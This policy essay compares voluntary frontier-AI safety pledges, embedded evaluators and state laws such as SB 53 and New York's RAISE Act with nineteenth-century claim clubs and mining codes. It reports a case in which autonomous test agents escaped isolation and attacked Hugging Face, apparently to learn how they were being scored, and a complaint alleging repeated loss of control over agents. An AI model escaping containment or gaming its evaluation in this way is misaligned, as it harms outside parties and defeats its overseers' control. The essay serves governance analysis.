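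On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk founded both. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, are not on the list. The commitment has four points:

- technical controls, so that models don't hack or enter computer systems they aren't supposed to
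- an internal team with enough authority to monitor what models can do and how they behave
- audits by independent outsiders
- a committee of independent board members to review the company's progress

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters, "this is a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump announced no means of enforcing the agreement, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and continued to oppose federal legislation.

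In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would therefore reduce the harm.

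The new commitments are fewer and easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, since a company either has an auditor or it doesn't. But none of the four points, as Duball describes them, would require a company to hold back a model it could not make safe, so in that respect the Joint Commitment is weaker than what companies promised at Seoul.

The original agreement had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported the dates on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

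| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

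All of this remains voluntary, and the board meeting is only an aim. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that the companies and the task force have not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, which will make it hard for an auditor to judge whether a company has complied. A company can also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

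## Which of the frontier conditions do AI commitments meet?

The table compares AI companies with the frontier on each of several conditions that helped frontier rules hold. One condition was easy detection. Anyone walking past a mining claim could see whether a man was working it, so a camp didn't need auditors, whereas six AI companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire outside ones. The verdicts in the table are inferences from two separate bodies of evidence, not findings by historians or by people who study AI companies.

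| Frontier condition | AI companies in late 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | A few companies meet again with every new model | Strong, unless one expects to win outright |
| Cheap detection | Training and internal use happen out of sight | Weak |
| Usable sanction | Criticism and loss of cooperation | Weak |
| Rules that bind newcomers | A pledge binds only its signers | Absent |
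| Modest prize | A lead could be worth a fortune | Absent |
| Rivals with the law on their side | Non-signers may lawfully ignore a pledge | Strong, which is bad for the pledges |
| Outsiders without a voice | The public bears risks that companies choose | Strong, which is bad for the public |
| Prospect of ratification | Depends on legislatures | Uncertain |

### Seeing whether a rival has cheated

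A company's competitors can't see how long it tested a model before its staff began using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. It adds that, in several respects, AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

Testing a finished model reveals only some of its risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone.

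Companies can examine each other's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. But Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the exercise covered only publicly released models.

Outsiders can see more if companies let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that companies can accept limits on frontier development that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, outside monitoring is difficult at least partly because companies control who gets access.

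### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

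A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR soon provided some evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

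Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, since spreading such methods might be dangerous, but the removal also protects Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell how much each reason mattered. An AI company may have to reveal valuable methods to prove that it is being careful, whereas a miner gave nothing away by letting his neighbours see him dig.

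OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
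| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosure of limits | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access it requested and OpenAI refused |

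OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a tighter restriction. If such a model behaved badly, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get any further access they ask for.

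Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

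Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

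Outsiders can see much more than they could in 2023, when companies mostly described their own tests. But they still need the companies' permission, and a company with something to hide could limit their access or refuse it. The mining codes also rewarded people for catching violations, because a man who noticed an idle claim could take it. Someone who shows that an AI company skipped a test gains no similar right to its model.

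### What companies can do to each other

Claim clubs could expel a member or send a crowd to his cabin. An AI company can criticize a rival, stop sharing information about threats with it, or try to hire away its staff. It can also retaliate by relaxing its own safeguards.

Retaliation in kind is the standard way to enforce cooperation in a repeated game. It would have made some sense between two squatters, since a man who took his neighbour's land risked losing his own. When the rule concerns public safety, much of the harm from retaliation falls on the public, which then faces two careless companies instead of one. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model is a restrained form of retaliation in kind, although OpenAI presents it as a judgement about risk rather than a punishment.

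Several companies acting together could put more pressure on a rival, but American antitrust law limits what they may agree to do. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to stop developing a dangerous model restricts output, so a court might find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

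Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When one company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the company would stop developing it, and other companies would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how they came to stop:

- If each company decides for itself, with no express or implied agreement, the risk is small.
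- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each makes its own agreement with the same auditor, who tells them all to stop when one fails, a court might still see a restriction on output. Independent, objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

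The Omaha club's plan to have one man bid for all its members at the land sale would probably be criminal bid-rigging today. AI companies therefore can't legally copy one of the most effective things a frontier group did together, and the ban on bid-rigging exists largely to protect outsiders like the Treasury.

Felstead thinks most other safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of accidents, would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies may avoid it anyway because they can't be sure. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and even new guidelines would not stop private parties from suing. Felstead suggests that Congress allow joint pauses if they are transparent, limited in time and open to review. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel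 and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill, still only proposed in August 2026, that would protect legitimate cooperation on AI security.

Four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause unilaterally, but antitrust law did not compel them to, because a company that pauses alone makes no agreement with anyone. The law mainly obstructs the joint pause that several of them now say they would prefer.

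*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The Authority can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. A company could keep operating after being expelled from a voluntary AI body. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests won't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix what the tests find.

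### Companies that never signed

A mining code also bound latecomers, but an AI pledge applies only to the companies that sign it. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 covers six American companies, and a developer that stayed out breaks no promise by ignoring it. Such a developer is a little like the settlers who filed on land that a claim club's members were holding. Club members could threaten to drown those settlers, but AI companies can't make such threats against a developer.

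Chinese developers are the most important non-signers. As of late 2026, they make the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which trail the strongest American models by some months. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If an American company withholds a dangerous ability, that may protect the public only until an open model catches up. The delay can still be valuable, for example if software companies use it to repair flaws that the new models would exploit.

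Chinese companies have made their own safety promises, so they don't simply reject such rules, but they had no part in writing the American ones. Miners' meetings usually let American latecomers vote, which gave them some reason to accept the result. AI developers have no comparable meeting. In September Elon Musk urged leading American and Chinese developers to let their rivals test new models before release. Rubio-Licht expects it would be difficult to get the Chinese companies to cooperate.

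The cost of training the largest models keeps out most newcomers, a barrier that frontier mining lacked. This barrier makes agreement easier among the companies at the top of the industry. Open weights partly undo the advantage, because a new company can build on a published model instead of paying to train its own from scratch.

### A prize worth cheating for

AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, and in the simple game used earlier for frontier groups, that gives them a reason to keep their rules. But the gain from cheating once may be enormous. A company might think that the first to build a much more powerful model would use it to build the next one faster, and that nobody would catch up.

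Suppose, with invented figures, that such a lead is worth 1,000 and that skipping a round of safety tests raises a company's chance of winning it by one percentage point. Skipping the tests is then worth 10. Suppose also that rivals who find out impose a penalty of 2 in every later period, and that the company values each period at 90 per cent of the one before. If rivals are certain to find out, the penalties add up to 18 and the company runs the tests. If they have only one chance in four of finding out, the expected penalty falls to 4.5 and the company skips the tests.

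The company's expectations about the future matter just as much. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone will win the race before the next period, it should value that period at no more than half of this one. Even if detection is certain, the total penalty is then only 2. Ellickson suspected that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk broke their rules because they saw their industry ending. An AI company could have the same reason to break its commitments, even in a booming industry, if it believed that one of the next few models would decide the race.

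This probably overstates the danger in some ways. Nobody has shown that a lead would be decisive, and a company that expected an unsafe model to harm its own staff or customers would have a reason to test it even if no rivals were watching. But believing that a lead would be decisive can make a company less likely to keep its promise, even if the belief is false.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask their own employers to slow down alone, which suggests they thought no single company could solve the problem. The signers may be more worried than colleagues who didn't sign. The letter is better evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure than that the pressure has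 changed what the companies do, since it doesn't show that any company has cut a particular test.

OpenAI's charter includes a promise aimed directly at this problem. The company commits to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company that expected to help the winner would have less reason to cut corners to win. But the charter doesn't define which projects qualify, and it gives only an example of when the promise might apply. Felstead adds that the help would probably require an agreement with the other company, which could raise antitrust problems.

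### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were autonomous models whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, much as farmers on the Yuba had no vote at the miners' meetings. It was better placed than the farmers because investigators could trace the harm to one company, and it also had the technical knowledge to understand what had happened. A member of the public harmed because a company skipped a safety test might have neither advantage.

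No group of AI companies had the power to discipline OpenAI, but publicity worked to some extent as a sanction. According to NPR, details of the attack shook the field, Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators, and Altman's promise followed. Competition can therefore push companies towards caution for a while, if customers and the public are watching. The programme OpenAI announced two months later was narrower than the promise, so the effect may fade as attention moves elsewhere. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, whereas no squatter or miner could have persuaded a state to sue so quickly on behalf of a stranger.

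Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about using it as an evaluator. This would let one injured outsider inspect a company, though not the company that injured it. Most people affected by AI will never get such an invitation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles to AI and argues that a commons differs from a company most sharply because affected people have the right to help change its rules, while a company's owners set the rules. By that test, the safety frameworks are company policies, even when several companies adopt similar ones.

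### Is safety too different from property?

One objection would make most of this comparison irrelevant. Frontier property rules mainly served the people who kept them, so the claim clubs may show how competitors divide up something valuable but not how they might protect everyone else. Hydraulic mining would then be the right precedent, and the miners stopped only when a federal court ordered them to.

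This seems right about the most expensive promises, especially the promise to stop. It is less convincing about promises that benefit the companies making them. Sharing warnings about attacks, for instance, is more like a cattlemen's joint roundup than a dam for holding back mud.

The companies also share some of the damage if one firm's accident turns the public against them all. Suppose six equal companies would each lose 10 after a serious accident. A company that raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points then adds 6 to the industry's expected loss, but only 1 to its own. It will take the risk for any gain above 1 unless its rivals can make it compensate them for the other 5. Even so, bearing one-sixth of the loss gives it a far stronger reason for care than a miner had when 10,000 men were dumping gravel into the same river. These figures exclude losses outside the industry,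 which could be much larger.

AI companies are few and deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation is more plausible among them than among the forty-niners, who were mostly strangers. These conditions don't ensure that the companies will cooperate on behalf of the public. Wyoming's big ranchers also knew each other well, and they used their association against people it excluded.

A second objection concerns harms that nobody can undo. The Supreme Court gave Baker back his land after more than thirteen years, and a miner who lost a claim could look for another. Frontier groups also had room to experiment, because a bad code usually ruined only one camp and left the next free to try something else. AI companies are not separated from the rest of the world in this way, so one company's failure can harm people outside it. Penalties are useless if a disaster leaves nobody able to impose them,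 and a company can't take back model weights that strangers have already copied.

People who expect companies to learn from experience can reply that smaller accidents will probably come first. The break-in at Hugging Face was a smaller accident, and it helped bring evaluators into two companies within four months, whereas the farmers on the Yuba waited seven years for an injunction. But early accidents help only if the worst failures resemble them closely enough for someone to recognize those failures in time.

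## Are governments turning AI companies' promises into law?

American states and the European Union have started to give AI companies' safety frameworks legal force, but Congress has done nothing comparable. On the frontier, governments adopted the squatters' and miners' rules with changes but refused to give cattlemen the range. California's AI law most resembles the state's treatment of the mining codes in 1851, because it enforces rules that other people write.

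### California enforces the companies' own words

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient to protect the public.

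The main duties apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights.

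The company must also summarize its risk assessments in a public report when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The 2023 White House promises did not cover internal use.

A company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain much more by skipping a test. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. This may matter more, because outsiders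 would rarely know about a violation.

But the act sets no minimum level of safety. A company chooses its own thresholds and can weaken them later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not forbid the kind of change that turned firm promises to pause into conditional ones.

SB 53 gives companies more freedom to change their own rules than the 1851 law gave miners. A miner who wanted to leave his claim idle for longer had to win a vote at a meeting, possibly against men who hoped to take the claim. Under SB 53, each company writes and amends its own rule without needing anyone else's vote.

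### What does a framework require?

The first public dispute over compliance began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the company's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

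OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording's meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

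The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The mining codes had a similar weakness, since most required miners to work their claims but hardly any defined abandonment. In California's diggings, though, neighbours, and later judges, decided what the rule meant. If OpenAI can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, the duty to comply constrains it much less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, already considered the law's minimum requirements very low, describing them as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

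### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The largest developers must publish a framework and register with the state, which opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

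A third state, Illinois, has passed a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two states' laws. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. That preserves something like the promise to stop, although each company still proposes its own test of what is acceptable.

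| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

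California and New York both exempt companies' incident reports from their public records laws. Officials will learn more than they did under voluntary promises, but the public may not. But California's emergency office must publish anonymized totals each year, beginning in 2027.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He argued in his announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

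The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and does not mention SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

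Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

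If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have more reason to keep voluntary promises. A company may be free not to promise careful testing, but if it tells customers that it tests carefully and doesn't, the law can punish it. This could also encourage companies to promise less, or to word their promises more vaguely.

OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require it to report this attack. Most incidents that the act requires companies to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The act could still come into the case indirectly, because breaking another law can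 count as an unlawful business practice.

The older laws also offer a stronger remedy. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces only a fine, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties could be small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, or $400,000 in total if each committed 80 violations. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far higher figure.

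Edwards Woodruff's case against the hydraulic miners was also a nuisance suit, and he too wanted a court order more than money. He had to wait until mud covered his fields. The miners' customs did not help him, whereas Bonta can at least quote OpenAI's assurances against the company.

California also had another kind of leverage over OpenAI, which began as a charity and so had to negotiate with the state when it wanted to restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Attorney General announced that he had secured concessions, including that safety would be a priority. Few other AI companies have a charity's assets to protect, so this method probably won't work on many of them.

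### Washington and the states

The federal government has so far not turned the companies' promises into law. President Trump still opposed federal legislation when he hosted the signing of the Joint Commitment in September. His administration has not published the voluntary testing framework that was due by 1 August under a June 2026 order.

Trump's administration has also tried to stop the states from acting. A federal law "preempts" a state law when it overrides it, which is a different meaning from preemption on the frontier, a settler's right to buy the land he occupied. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but the threat of a lawsuit might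 make a state more cautious.

California's legislators anticipated overlap with federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let companies satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equally strict federal standard.

Congress ignored the gold miners until 1866. In the meantime, California could tell its judges to respect the mining codes, but it could not give anyone title to federal land. States have more power over AI because they don't need federal permission to regulate a company doing business within their borders. Federal inaction therefore matters less for AI than it did for the miners, unless Congress overrides state laws without replacing them.

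### The Paris Declaration

Governments have also made promises alongside the companies. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Hugging Face signed too. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not.

The developers committed to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. It is easier to promise the ability to stop a model than to promise to stop one at a particular threshold.

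The declaration is not binding. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies it as a diplomatic statement, and it contains no penalties or complaints procedure. The signers committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but a company has to follow those standards only where a national law requires it. Mistral signed the declaration, which is a reason for caution because the company broke the promise it made at Seoul.

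### Giving private rules public force

Three prominent proposals would go beyond asking each company to keep its word. They differ mainly in how much they leave to private bodies.

*On Private Governance*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues for letting such bodies go first. Ball says that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe or reliable, so a government that wrote detailed rules now would probably get them wrong and be slow to correct them. Private bodies can experiment, and the government might later "codify the best practices that self-governance discovered", as he thinks it has often done in American history. The mining laws of 1866 and 1872 are a good example.

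Ball has since proposed that the government authorize private organizations to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to be certified would gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, and the government could withdraw a careless certifier's authority. This gives developers a reason to join voluntarily, but certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to be lenient with them. Ball accepts that private governance requires trust in the industry and is a risk, and he wants transparency rules and public oversight to limit that risk.

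Ball's essay compares regulating AI now to drafting environmental permits for a Mars colony while still on the way there. A reader objected that permits would become urgent if someone planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. That objection seems right. The main difficulty with waiting for good practice to emerge is that some AI failures might leave no chance to revise anything.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a single industry body, like the one for stockbrokers, to test models before release. It could not control a company that chose not to join unless a law made membership compulsory.

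Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the government the largest role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would let officials block risky training, and might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan is closer to the 1872 mining act than to SB 53, because it would replace each company's own standard with a national minimum.

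### Who would gain from such a law?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since a large company with a safety department can afford tests and paperwork more easily than a small rival.

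Evidence from the frontier partly supports this charge. Squatters got their low price, but the conditions Congress attached did not help the absentee members of the Fort Dodge club. Mining companies did better, because the 1866 act favoured the vein claims they were buying up. The first occupants gained from ratification in both cases, and how much depended on the limits that legislators added.

By that standard, SB 53 is hard to describe as a barrier against newcomers, because its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Its light demands on the companies it does cover are a clearer sign of industry influence. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Legislators also removed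 a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, which appears in an earlier version of the bill reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). None of this shows who asked for the changes, and legislators may have made them simply to get the bill passed.

Amodei's plan would be harder on the leading companies, because a compulsory wait would do most to hold back whichever company was ahead. Anthropic is currently one of the leaders. But a power to block training could protect the leaders if officials used it mostly against challengers. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture would depend on details such as its size threshold and who decides that a training run is too risky.

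The cattlemen's experience suggests that influence over enforcement matters as well as the text of the law. They failed to get title to the range, but they gained influence over grazing officials who relied on their advisory boards. AI regulators will also depend on the industry for expertise and for access to its models. If companies can also choose and pay their own evaluators, they could end up controlling how even a strict law is enforced.
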